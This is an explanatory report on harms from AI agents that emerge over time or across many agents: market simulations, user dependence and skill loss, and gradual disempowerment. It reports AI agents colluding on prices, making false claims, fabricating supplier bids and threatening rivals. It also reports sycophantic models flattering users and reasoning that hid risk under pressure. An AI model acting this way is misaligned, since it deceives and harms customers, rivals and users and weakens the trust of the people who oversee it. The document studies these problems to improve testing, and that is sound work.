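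The threat also changed the models' written reasoning about their choices. Without it, GPT-5.1's reasoning included a mention of harm or risk every time the model picked a harmful meme, compared with 43 percent of the time under the threat. A developer who relied on this reasoning would therefore have had less warning as the behaviour got worse.

This is mainly norm-breaking, since the instructions warned that moderators might remove unethical memes. But the agents may have misjudged their interests, because the more ethical ones finished higher overall when agents competed directly. The two shops, by contrast, earn more by exaggerating, so only a change in the market would remove the incentive. If an agent mistakenly believes that bad behaviour benefits it, its developer might be able to correct the belief.

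### A year of vending machines

The largest study of how agents talk to their competitors uses Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation run by the testing company Andon Labs. Usually, four agents each manage a vending machine at the same location for a simulated year. They start with $500, pay $2 a day in fees, buy stock and set prices. They can send one another emails, money and products. They are told to run the business profitably, and their instructions do not mention honesty or collusion.

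Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, analysed 2,583 emails that 13 models wrote in 20 of these simulated years. They counted an email as misaligned if it contained a false factual claim, manipulation, a threat or an attempt to coordinate prices or otherwise limit competition for customers. An AI judge classified the emails, and ordinary software checked factual claims against the simulation's records.

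By this measure, 12.6 percent of the emails were misaligned. Misaligned emails appeared in all 20 simulated years, and about three quarters of the agents sent at least one in a given year. In one such email, Claude Opus 4.6, writing as a vending operator called Charlie, invited a competitor to join several others in charging $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water.

The judge was fairly reliable but erred towards flagging too few emails. When Li and colleagues repeated the analysis with judges from two other companies, the rates were 11.5 and 10.4 percent. On 50 emails that one of the researchers had labelled by hand, the judge caught only four of the seven misaligned ones, so the true rate could be higher, but the sample is too small to estimate by how much.

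It is less clear how much of this the agents intended. About 65 percent of the misaligned emails made false factual claims, often about payments. Li and colleagues had summaries of the agents' reasoning for 218 flagged emails. The summaries explicitly confirmed a bad intention for 33 of them, mostly cases of collusion, but never for a false factual claim.

Still, confusion doesn't explain all of the agent's behavior. All 137 false claims about payments concerned things the agent could have checked in its bank records, and in 73 percent of these cases it had looked at the records within the previous simulated day. Many of these claims might count as misalignment under Shah and colleagues' broad definition of "knowing", but they could be careless mistakes under a stricter definition that requires intent. The price-fixing proposals are clearer cases of norm-breaking.

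Low stock raised the odds that an agent would send a misaligned email to 1.58 times the usual level, and recently receiving one from the same competitor raised them to 1.65 times. If an email would otherwise have a 12.6 percent chance of being misaligned, having recently received one raises that chance to about 19 percent. The effect of low stock was weaker and statistically uncertain with the other two judges, but the effect of a competitor's behaviour remained in every check.

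That second result matters for testing because a developer who runs an agent among polite, scripted partners will measure a lower rate than the agent would show among agents that lie to it. The study found only associations, though, so it can't show that bad emails cause bad replies. Misaligned emails also became less common over the year.

Li and colleagues found almost no correlation (-0.07) between a model's capability and its rate of misaligned emails. They ranked the capability of 12 models by how much each earned when it ran the business alone. Stronger models also didn't single out weaker ones. Twelve models are too few to rule out a moderate link, but the data give no reason to expect the problem to disappear as models improve.

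On average, models earned $1,447 in competition and $3,076 alone. Most of the difference could come from sharing customers, which is a normal effect of competition, although the result resembles the example of the two shops, where rivalry leaves both poorer. Li and colleagues don't attribute the difference to the misaligned emails.

Their definition also excludes much of what this section covers, because they never count an agent's independent decision to raise, cut or match a price as misaligned. That is sensible for detecting misconduct, but a market in which every agent behaved acceptably and customers still suffered would get a perfect score.

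Andon Labs' own accounts of later models don't show steady progress. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 joined price cartels less often than earlier Claude models but also earned less. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes a return to the older tactics. Fable 5 was the only one of three competing models to initiate price collusion, and it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. It also lied to a supplier about having a cheaper offer.

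One of Fable 5's plans is a better example of lawful harm to outsiders. The plan was to supply a competitor with stock and make him so dependent that Fable 5 could dictate his prices. Selling wholesale to a rival is usually legal, and the owner would profit, but the competitor and his customers would be worse off.

Cartel members face a version of the two shops' problem, because each can gain by secretly charging less. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a simulation in which GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price to its competitors and soon sold below it, which in this case was good for customers. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, and fabricated bids from suppliers along the way.

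### Price wars without lies

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) comes closest to testing whether agents' combined actions cause harm. In its simulation "The Crash", five firms run by the same model sell the same product for 365 days. Each unit costs a firm $1, and each firm also pays $2 a day in overheads. Customers compare a few firms and buy from the cheapest. The firms don't send messages, and they have nothing to lie about because the product is always the same.

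| Model running the five firms | Firms that went bankrupt | Average final price, as a multiple of unit cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 3.42 |
| GPT 5.4 | 67% | 3.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 1.94 |

When each customer compared three firms, the firms run by Gemini undercut one another until they were selling below cost, and most of them failed. After this short period of low prices, the survivor had a monopoly and raised its price to more than three times its cost. No firm had deceived anyone or broken a rule.

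Giving customers more information made this worse. When customers could compare all five firms, more than 65 percent of firms failed with every model, even when the researchers had told all five to keep prices above cost. A regulator who made comparison easier, assuming that this always helps customers, could make such a market less stable.

The simulation's harsh conditions may exaggerate the result. According to the profit formula, a tax takes 5 percent of each firm's cash every day, which would halve idle savings in about two weeks and leave little to survive a bad period. The firms were also told to sell above cost, so it is odd that so many failed. Either they disobeyed, or something other than the price war, such as overheads or unsold stock, was ruining them. Each setting had only three runs, so 87 percent means 13 firms out of 15.

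Sonnet's firms survived in the same market where most of Gemini's failed. This complicates Shevlane and colleagues' view that testing a model reveals little about structural risks, because the outcome here depended heavily on the model. A developer could have discovered this before release by running five copies of the model together. Running one copy against a fixed list of prices would probably not have revealed it.

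A firm that refuses to follow a price cut may lose its customers the same day, so each cut can be reasonable even if the series of cuts pushes prices below cost and ruins the business. The losses may still be a mistake in Shah and colleagues' sense, since the owners surely didn't want to go bankrupt, and a smarter model might avoid them. But Karten and colleagues found no tendency for larger models to do better.

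They propose a wider standard, "economic alignment", under which an agent should serve its owner but also help keep the market stable and protect people from exploitation. To show that developers can train for it, they taught a small model to hold its price steady. After this training, 68 percent of the ordinary firms around it survived, compared with none before.

Their score for economic alignment has four equally weighted parts: stability, resistance to fraud, the survival of firms, and profit. None measures how much customers pay. A cartel that quietly kept prices high and steady could do very well on three of the four. The trained model charged about twice its cost, and the score can't show whether that price is fair or too high. Anyone who wants to align agents with "the market" still has to decide whose interests in the market come first.

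Karten and colleagues also simulated a used-car market in which one operator secretly ran several seller accounts and passed off poor cars as good ones. The researchers instructed the seller to commit this fraud, so the simulation tests how well buyers' agents resist misuse and isn't evidence that honest agents produce bad markets.

### High prices without an agreement

Competing agents can also keep prices high. Economists call this tacit collusion when the sellers make no agreement but each learns that undercutting leads to retaliation. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues showed that fairly simple learning algorithms could do this. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer reported in 2024 that agents based on large language models could too, when they could see one another's prices.

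Repetition can make honesty the more profitable choice for the two shops. Suppose each shop stays honest until the other exaggerates, then exaggerates in every later round. Suppose also that profit in the next round is worth 95 percent as much as profit now. Staying honest is then worth 10 / (1 - 0.95) = 200. A shop that exaggerates gets 14 once and 8 in every later round, which is worth 14 + (0.95 × 8) / (1 - 0.95) = 166. Honesty is at least as profitable as exaggerating whenever the next round's profit is worth at least two thirds of today's.

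Customers benefit when patient sellers stay honest in this way. But the same calculation applies when sellers choose between charging a high price and undercutting each other, instead of between being honest and exaggerating. Patient sellers then keep prices high at the customers' expense.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, started with two identical agents that valued the next round at 95 percent of the current one. In a typical run, one agent opened at $5.00 and the other at $1.80. They tried different prices for about 75 rounds, then settled within a cent of each other near $1.79, an outcome the researchers classify as collusion. In their written reasoning, the agents often mentioned stability and wanting to avoid a price war. The researchers made only ten runs because running many rounds with several models is expensive, so they looked for consistent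 patterns instead of precise estimates.

The collusion weakened when the agents differed from one another, as they usually would in a real market. The risk is therefore greater if most shops buy their pricing agent from the same company than if each shop uses a different model with different instructions. The number of AI developers could then affect grocery prices, even though no developer sells groceries or wants them to cost more.

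This is a fairly clear case of harm that comes only from the agents' combined actions. Each agent sets its own price, tells no lies and makes money for its owner. Competition law generally prohibits agreements between competitors, and these agents have made none. Li and colleagues looked for misconduct in emails, so they would not have flagged these agents.

Taken together, the pricing experiments make it hard to predict what a group of agents will do from how each behaves alone. Prices fell below cost in one simulation and stayed above the competitive level in the other. The number of firms, the agents' patience and the mix of models all differed, and no experiment has yet varied them all in one market. (None of this settles how far simulated markets predict real ones.)

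### Making exaggeration expensive

If the problem comes from the incentives, changing them may work better than changing the agent. In the two-shop example, suppose a regulator makes each shop that exaggerates pay the 5 it costs customers. Exaggerating against an honest rival now earns 9 instead of 14, less than the 10 from honesty. Against a rival that exaggerates, it earns 3 instead of 8, less than the 4 from honesty. Both shops become honest, and neither agent needs retraining.

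In practice, a marketplace seldom knows which claims are false. Yang and colleagues designed a penalty that relies only on customer complaints, some of which are mistaken. It lowers a seller's reputation by

c × (1 + λr) × max(0, D - τ)

where D is the rate of complaints, r is the seller's current reputation from 0 to 1, and c sets the overall severity. The threshold τ, about 7.5 percent in their simulation, forgives the complaints that even an honest seller receives. The factor λ, about 3.6, makes the penalty stricter for sellers with good reputations, because buyers check their claims less and so complain less often about each lie.

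The agents became more honest when a short note, sent after their reputation had fallen, prompted them to reconsider what they had been doing. An agent whose lies did not affect its reputation kept lying. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that the others were protecting their sales rather than simply obeying the rule in their instructions.

In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), sellers run by GPT-4o misstated the quality of their goods when customer ratings were the only safeguard. The deception decreased when sellers could deposit money as a guarantee that a product was as good as advertised. A misled buyer could pay a small fee to challenge the claim and collect the deposit.

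Both remedies work only when a seller makes a false claim that somebody can eventually detect. They would do nothing about Gemini's price war or about two agents that keep prices high without communicating, because customers in those markets get exactly what the seller described.

### Market tests in system cards

Developers have begun to test models in business simulations. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes Vending-Bench 2, in which a model runs a vending business without rival agents. According to *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026), a short summary of the 212-page document, the model earned $8,017, up from a previous best of $5,478. The summary presents this as better long-term planning, which makes it a capability result. It separately lists price collusion, deception and false claims as problems that came with a stronger motivation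 to win.

On that account, the same kind of simulation produces both a capability score and a safety warning. A developer that tries to raise the score may therefore also be rewarding the behaviour that the warning is about, much as El and Zou did on purpose. Opus 4.8 behaved better but earned less, which suggests that good conduct and earnings can conflict. However, earnings and misaligned emails were not linked across 12 models, which suggests that they don't have to.

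The warning concerns norm-breaking, so it fits into the existing tests for misalignment. However, none of the capability thresholds in the OpenAI and Anthropic frameworks covers markets. Developers can consider collusion when they judge a model's overall behaviour, but no stated level of collusion would delay a release.

Testing whether agents' combined behavior is harmful would require a different set-up, with many agents in one market and measurements of the effects on customers and other outsiders. A developer could run such a test with copies of its own model, as Karten and colleagues did. Testing its model alongside competitors' unreleased models would be harder, and the result could change whenever a competitor updated its model or many shops switched models.

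## Harm to individuals that builds up over months of use

Cumulative harm is negligible in each use but serious in total, either because one person uses a system many times or because many people use it. The agents in the market simulations hurt customers and rivals, whereas cumulative harm often falls on the users themselves, who may be happy with every answer they get.

Small harms can accumulate or compound. They accumulate when they add up steadily, so the hundredth use does about as much damage as the first. They compound when each harm makes the next one more likely or more serious. If a student has a chatbot write one essay a week, and each time learns a little less than he would have by writing it himself, the loss accumulates. If his own writing then becomes so weak that he needs the chatbot for two essays a week, and later three, the loss compounds.

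### The arithmetic

When harms only accumulate, the total is a product of three numbers:

total harm = users × uses per user × average harm per use

Suppose, using invented figures, that 200 million people each ask a chatbot for advice about money 300 times a year, and that its slightly too agreeable answers cost them an average of two cents per use. They would lose $1.2 billion a year in total, or an average of $6 each. The total exceeds the $1 billion in California's definition of catastrophic risk, but that definition covers only single incidents.

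An average loss of two cents per use could mean that everyone loses two cents each time, or that one answer in 50,000 costs somebody $1,000. In the second case, 1.2 million answers cause all the losses, and a developer could look for them and fix them. The average also has to be a net figure. If the same chatbot saves people five cents per use in other ways, they benefit overall, and if they would otherwise have taken equally bad advice from someone else, the chatbot has cost them nothing.

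The formula fails when use compounds, because the number of uses is no longer fixed. Suppose a woman makes 100 personal decisions a month and leaves 10 of them to a chatbot. The table compares steady use with use that grows by 10 percent a month.

| Decisions left to the chatbot | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 12 | Month 24 | Total over 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady use | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 240 |
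| Use grows by 10 percent a month | 10 | 11 | 29 | 90 | 885 |

A one-month test would find no difference between the two patterns, and a two-month test would find a difference of one decision. After two years the growing pattern has produced almost four times as many. (Growth would have to stop soon afterwards, since she has only 100 decisions to give away.)

Harm can also fade. If people recover from half of their remaining harm each month, a constant amount of new harm each month never builds up to more than twice that amount. In the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues that compared AI with human persuaders, most of the AI's effect on political opinions had disappeared when participants were surveyed again five to ten months after the conversations. Only a study that follows the same people for long enough can show whether a harm is growing, levelling off or fading.

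### Emotional reliance

Emotional reliance means that someone depends on a chatbot for comfort or company so much that their relationships, duties or health suffer. The best-known experiment on it, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), is a four-week study by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. They asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

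People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and they socialised less with other people. But the researchers assigned only a minimum amount of use, so lonely people may simply have chosen to talk to it more. The conditions the researchers did assign had smaller and less consistent effects. For example, personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones, but also tended to make them less dependent. Because everyone in the study used a chatbot, the study can't show whether using one for a month is worse than not using one.

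A later set of trials varied how the model behaved, which developers control. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk and colleagues adjusted a model's internal activity to make it seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly, and tested the versions on 3,532 people. Over four weeks, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less over time, but they showed more signs of attachment and a stronger intention to seek AI companionship. A month of heavy use brought no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health.

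This is the closest thing to experimental evidence that the harm compounds, because use seemed to make people want more use while they enjoyed it less. But the evidence covers only four weeks, and intending to seek companionship is different from giving up one's friends.

Longer studies exist, but they observe people instead of assigning them to groups. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) looked for links between Claude users' wellbeing and the way they used AI. Anews' *Intentional Claude users report higher well-being, Anthropic study finds* (2026) reports that Anthropic surveyed 2,192 people in March and 624 of them again in September. Time spent with Claude had almost no relationship with wellbeing. People who felt in control of their AI use tended to do better, and those who felt resigned to it tended to do worse.

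That appears to conflict with the MIT result, which linked heavier use to loneliness. But the two studies measured different things, and someone can be satisfied with life in general and still depend on a chatbot more than they would like. Anthropic also lost about 72 percent of its sample between the surveys, and people whose lives had gone badly wrong may have been less likely to answer the second one.

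An earlier Anthropic study of emotional conversations could not address dependence. To protect privacy, the researchers looked at clusters of conversations from many users and did not follow individuals over time, according to Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025). Slow harm is hard to study under such limits, because researchers would need to follow one person's chats for months, which privacy rules should make difficult.

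### Loss of skill

When a machine does the work, people can fail to learn a skill or lose one they already have. Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied the first problem in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* with 52 programmers, most of them junior, who knew Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. All of them completed a short programming job with Trio, and a randomly chosen half had an AI assistant. Afterwards they took a quiz without help.

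The programmers with the assistant scored 50 percent on average, and those without it scored 67 percent. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a person needs to supervise an AI programmer. The assistant saved about two minutes, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. Some people in the AI group learned well, mostly those who asked the assistant to explain things, while those who handed over the whole job learned little. But the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so the more curious ones might have learned more anyway.

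The trial isolates the effect of the assistant well, but it covers a single sitting. It can't show whether the gap would widen over a year of such jobs or close as soon as the programmers needed Trio again. It also doesn't show anyone getting worse at something they could already do.

The main evidence for loss of skill comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for spotting polyps in late 2021. It compares 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the system's introduction with 648 from the three months after, all done without the system. It measures the share of examinations that found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous.

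That share fell from 28.4 percent to 22.4 percent, a drop of about 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and the apparent decline took only a few months.

The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time, such as the mix of patients or the doctors' workload. It also does not show that the AI system harmed patients overall, because examinations with the system switched on may have found more adenomas. The disadvantage appears when the system is off or wrong, as in the earlier hypothetical about radiologists. The system was a specialised image detector, so no test of a frontier chatbot would have involved it, but the same mechanism could apply to any tool that notices things for its user.

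Anthropic's survey provides weak evidence about chatbots. Among the 624 people who answered twice, the average rating of their own capabilities fell from 4.21 to 4.12 on a five-point scale. Among those aged 18 to 24, it fell by 0.27 points, three times as much. According to Anews, Anthropic found no evidence that changes in Claude use explained the decline, and people who increased their use felt, if anything, slightly more capable.

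Exame's *Usar o Claude faz diferença no bem-estar?* (2026) points out that the participants were paid volunteers rating themselves, and that nobody tested their skills. The study also had no comparison group of non-users. Young people's confidence could have dropped for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a bad job market, in which case non-users would have shown the same drop. The Polish doctors are another reason to be cautious about self-ratings, because a doctor who misses a polyp doesn't know it.

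### Flattery and weakened judgement

A user's judgement weakens if they stop checking what a chatbot tells them. In its work on disempowerment patterns, Anthropic examined 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations to try to count those in which this might be happening. It looked for "severe disempowerment" potential, meaning that the AI's role in shaping someone's beliefs, values or actions was so extensive that it fundamentally compromised their judgement. In a milder case, a user sends a confrontational message exactly as Claude drafted it, then regrets it.

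Severe potential appeared in roughly one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 conversations, depending on the domain. These rates are low, but if people held 100 million conversations a day (an invented figure), 10,000 to 100,000 of them would have severe potential. The cases most often involved people who repeatedly sought Claude's guidance on personal and emotionally charged decisions, so the same few people may account for many of them.

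Anthropic could see a conversation but usually not what the person did afterwards, so the figures show potential harm, not how many people were harmed. They could also miss harm that builds slowly. A user who asks one harmless question a day for a year, and gradually stops deciding anything alone, might never have a conversation that looks severe.

Users tended to rate the potentially disempowering exchanges favourably, so a developer that trains on users' approval can end up rewarding the harm. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2025) reports the same pattern for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. In two experiments with 1,604 people, those who got flattering answers about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also trusted the flattering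 model more and were more willing to use it again. If that willingness lasts, the harm could build up with repeated use, but the experiments measured willingness right after a brief exposure.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that flattered users so heavily that the company began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The update did well in standard tests and in a trial with a small group of users, though some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it launched the update.

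Users noticed this within days, so it was not itself a slow harm. It is better evidence of what the tests miss than of the damage flattery does. A model half as flattering would probably have passed the same checks, and users might not have complained for months.

GPT-4o stayed in use after OpenAI withdrew the update, and more serious allegations followed. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report from October 2026 that linked at least seven suicides, one murder-suicide and one mass shooting to extended ChatGPT conversations in 2025. These links don't establish that the chatbot caused any of the deaths. At least 13 lawsuits alleged harm from GPT-4o. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o and reports that GPT-5 cut sycophancy by more than two thirds.

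### What the wellbeing tests look for

Developers now test for some of these harms. Anthropic's system cards have a section on user wellbeing, which in the card for Claude Opus 4.6 covers child safety, suicide and self-harm, and eating disorders. A tester can recognise most of these dangers in a single conversation, and a wrong answer can do serious damage at once. None of the three subjects concerns skills, and the section covers dependence only where it relates to them.

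OpenAI has gone further on reliance. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (October 2025) introduced a benchmark for emotional reliance alongside one for mental health. The company had worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an update that it says reduced undesirable responses by 65 to 80 percent. In an accompanying post, OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models, and estimated that about 0.15 percent of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. If that share has stayed the same, it would now be about 1.5 million people.

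The reliance benchmark scores the model's replies to users who seem too attached to it. This is useful because a model that encourages users to see their friends is presumably better than one that asks them to stay. But a good score doesn't show that users become less reliant, because the benchmark doesn't measure what they do after reading the reply.

In September 2026 OpenAI broadened its mental health tests beyond emergencies with MentalHealthBench, a benchmark that more than 80 licensed experts helped build. *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) says that most mental health evaluations had concentrated on emergencies, which left a gap around everyday stress and difficult relationships. The following month OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) listed the benchmark among the tests for two models, along with mental health tests in which a simulated user pressures the model.

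Transluce, an independent research organisation, has checked part of this work by simulating more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 variants of AI models released between May 2024 and July 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised information on how real users talk to their chatbots, which made the simulations more realistic. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis but still sometimes struggled with less clear cases, such as role-play about suicide.

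So the tests seem to push developers towards better behaviour, at least on the harms they cover. Anthropic is also funding more of them. Its *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* announces $5 million in grants for independent research and asks applicants to state exactly what they measure and why it matters. The company also wants tests to count needless refusals as failures, since a model could otherwise avoid every harm by refusing to talk.

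### From single answers to whole conversations

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations*, published on 13 November 2026, says that a safety evaluation is essentially a way to answer the question, "Given a specific input, did the model do the right thing?" It also recommends looking beyond single questions. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, quotes Anthropic's warning that a model which handles the first message well "may respond inappropriately by the fifth".

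Anthropic's method uses one AI model to play the user and respond to the tested model's answers, so that each conversation can develop differently. The tested model fails if any one of its responses is inappropriate, Business Standard reports. In one romance scam scenario, the user claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. The questions look innocent at first, but the whole conversation shows that the user intends to target vulnerable people.

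Judging a conversation by its worst response catches harm that emerges gradually within it. In the scam example, the scammer eventually asks for something the model should refuse, so there is a bad response to find. The method is less suited to cumulative harm. Someone who asks for help with every email for two years may never get a bad response, and if each draft is polite and accurate, all of them would pass.

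A different approach is to score patterns of behaviour. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) turns findings from research on learning, mental health and other subjects into 809 measures of how a model behaves. For example, helping a student reason towards an answer counts as beneficial, while doing the task without any teaching counts as harmful. A developer could therefore include loss of skill in tests run before release.

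The study tested ten models in 48,540 simulated conversations, partly because some behaviours become worrying only through repetition. The models showed the desired behaviours in 68.7 percent of evaluations and avoided the harmful ones in 53.1 percent. Many scenarios deliberately push the model towards the harmful behaviour, so the second figure doesn't measure how often ordinary chats are harmful. In 83.3 percent of the conversations that experts reviewed, most of the experts agreed with the AI judge.

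The conversations had six turns each, a turn being roughly one message and one reply. Other tests of long interactions aren't much longer. *CompanionSafe* (2026) runs dialogues with AI companions at one, three, five and seven turns, which lets researchers compare the risk at different lengths. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) uses 20 turns, because in pilot runs of up to 30 most conversations had settled into a pattern by about the fifteenth. That is a sensible reason to stop a simulated conversation, but a single conversation doesn't show what happens when a real user comes back the next evening, perhaps in a worse mood, to a chatbot that may remember the last one.

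Even a model that rarely fails on a single response can fail often over long conversations. Digital Trends reports OpenAI's claim that newer models followed its safety policies in about 99 percent of responses during extended simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86 percent for an earlier model. If failures were independent, a model with a 99 percent rate would still fail at least once in 18 percent of 20-reply conversations and in 63 percent of sets of 100 replies. Real failures probably cluster in certain conversations, so a smaller share of users would be affected, but each of them more severely.

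### Tests that last weeks, and tests that can stop a release

The studies of people last far longer than the tests of models.

| Test or study | Duration | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Archiwaranguprok and colleagues | 6 turns | The model's behaviour towards a simulated user |
| *CompanionSafe* | Up to 7 turns | Whether an AI companion does something unsafe |
| *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* | 20 turns | The user's level of risk and the chatbot's response |
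| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | People's loneliness, dependence and social life |
| Budzyń and colleagues | 3 months before and 3 months after | Doctors' success at finding adenomas without AI |
| Anthropic | 6 months | People's ratings of their own wellbeing and capabilities |

None of the studies that lasted weeks or months compared a new model with its predecessor before release. Their results can influence how a developer trains its next model, but they come too late to inform the decision to release the model studied.

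One outside test partly covered long-term use by including old accounts. Business Today's *ChatGPT for teens may not be as safe as parents think* describes an assessment by the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the nonprofit Common Sense Media. ChatGPT is supposed to alert parents when a teenager may be in danger. On new accounts, testers talked for up to an hour about suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating, and no alert went out. Alerts came only on much older accounts that had accumulated weeks of sensitive conversations. The product therefore behaves differently after weeks of use, in this case more protectively, and a test that uses only new accounts would miss the difference.

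The same assessment set a threshold. The institute expects a chatbot to meet a standard of 95 percent on each of five severe harms, and ChatGPT fell short on three. This standard doesn't bind OpenAI. (The institute receives some of its money from the OpenAI Foundation and from companies whose products it tests, which it discloses.)

Most wellbeing tests run by developers have no published threshold. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reports these tests separately from the evaluations under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework. It found that the model performed comparably to its predecessor on child safety and mental health. Three weeks earlier, in the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had called the combined results on usage policy, wellbeing and bias "mixed" compared with Mythos 5, and it released the models. A mixed result may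 well be acceptable, but outsiders have no published threshold to check that judgement against.

OpenAI's thresholds for holding back a model still cover only its three tracked categories. Emotional reliance is not one of them in the GPT-6.2 system card.

Wellbeing results can delay a release. Anthropic's November advice says that safety evaluations inform the decision on whether a model is ready to deploy. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised more specifically to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its reliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch even when user trials give good results. That is the closest any of these companies has come to an evaluation that decides a release for this kind of harm. OpenAI did not publish a score at which the block would apply, so in practice the decision depends on the judgement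 of the people making it, as it did in April 2025.

### Human agency

CNA lists human agency among the core values of the October 2026 Model Spec, so OpenAI could use it as a standard to test against. Emotional reliance, loss of skill and weakened judgement would all be failures by that standard.

In *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI lists failures to follow Model Spec principles among the things its fixed tests check for, and says it is working to cover longer interactions. It gives no separate result for human agency. A model that asks "What do you think?" before it answers might do well on a test of human agency, but some users would find it maddening. Others have freely chosen to let a machine handle their tax return, and a model that insisted on teaching them tax law would respect their agency less.

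A direct measurement would check whether users, after three months with a new model, still make the decisions they want to make themselves and can manage without the chatbot when they have to. Anthropic's survey, which asked people whether they felt in control of their AI use, is a start. But the people who have lost the most control may be the least able to answer accurately, so a survey would also need a practical test, such as the quiz that Shen and Tamkin had programmers take without an assistant.

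## Gradual loss of human influence over society

Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. People hand over tasks to AI one at a time, usually for good reasons, until their wishes no longer have much effect on how society runs. This can happen without an AI system seizing power or anyone misusing AI.

A woman who leaves too many decisions to a chatbot can go back to making them herself. But if her bank, her employer and her town council all run on AI, changing her own habits wouldn't change how they operate.

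*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of the argument. It concludes that the process could end in an existential catastrophe, which here means that humanity permanently loses its say over its own future, even if people survive.

### Two forerunners

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a slow catastrophe. Machine learning works best when people can quickly measure whether it has succeeded. For example, a campaign can train a system to persuade voters by trying many messages and keeping the ones that work. Trial and error is much less useful for helping voters decide whether a candidate would bring about the kind of society they want.

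Christiano expected institutions to use AI to improve whatever they could measure. People would get richer for a while, but the measurements would gradually diverge from what people wanted. Police forces would reduce complaints by suppressing them, and investors would own ever more profitable companies while their advisers tricked them into thinking their money had changed something. He called this "going out with a whimper", and thought there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

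Andrew Critch put more weight on competition in a 2021 post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In his main story, companies adopt AI software that does their managers' work, and companies that hold back fall behind. The automated companies trade increasingly with one another. They also sell people so many cheap goods that nobody can make a legal case against them, because the legal test is how well consumers do. Eventually they use up farmland, drinking water and other things that people need but machines don't.

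Critch then varies the story, but it ends the same way each time. In one version engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and in another some banks automate and keep up with the companies. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that it tends towards the same result whoever carries out each step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one of them gets distracted, the rest keep going and she catches up. On this view, aligning one company's AI might do little to change the outcome.

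Both stories involve misaligned AI. Christiano's describes what happens if alignment fails, and the companies in Critch's pursue goals that don't match people's long-term welfare. Kulveit and colleagues rely less on misalignment, because they think people could lose their influence even if no AI system ever seeks power.

### Why institutions serve people at all

The argument starts from the claim that governments, markets and other large institutions serve people fairly well today, but not automatically. People influence institutions explicitly when they vote or choose what to buy, and implicitly because institutions need human labour and thought. A government that wants to crush a protest needs police officers willing to do it and taxpayers to fund them. A company that treats its staff badly enough loses them. This implicit influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without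 it.

*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether institutions currently serve people as well as Kulveit and colleagues assume. If they don't, the feedback that should correct institutions may already be too weak to support the policies Kulveit and colleagues propose.

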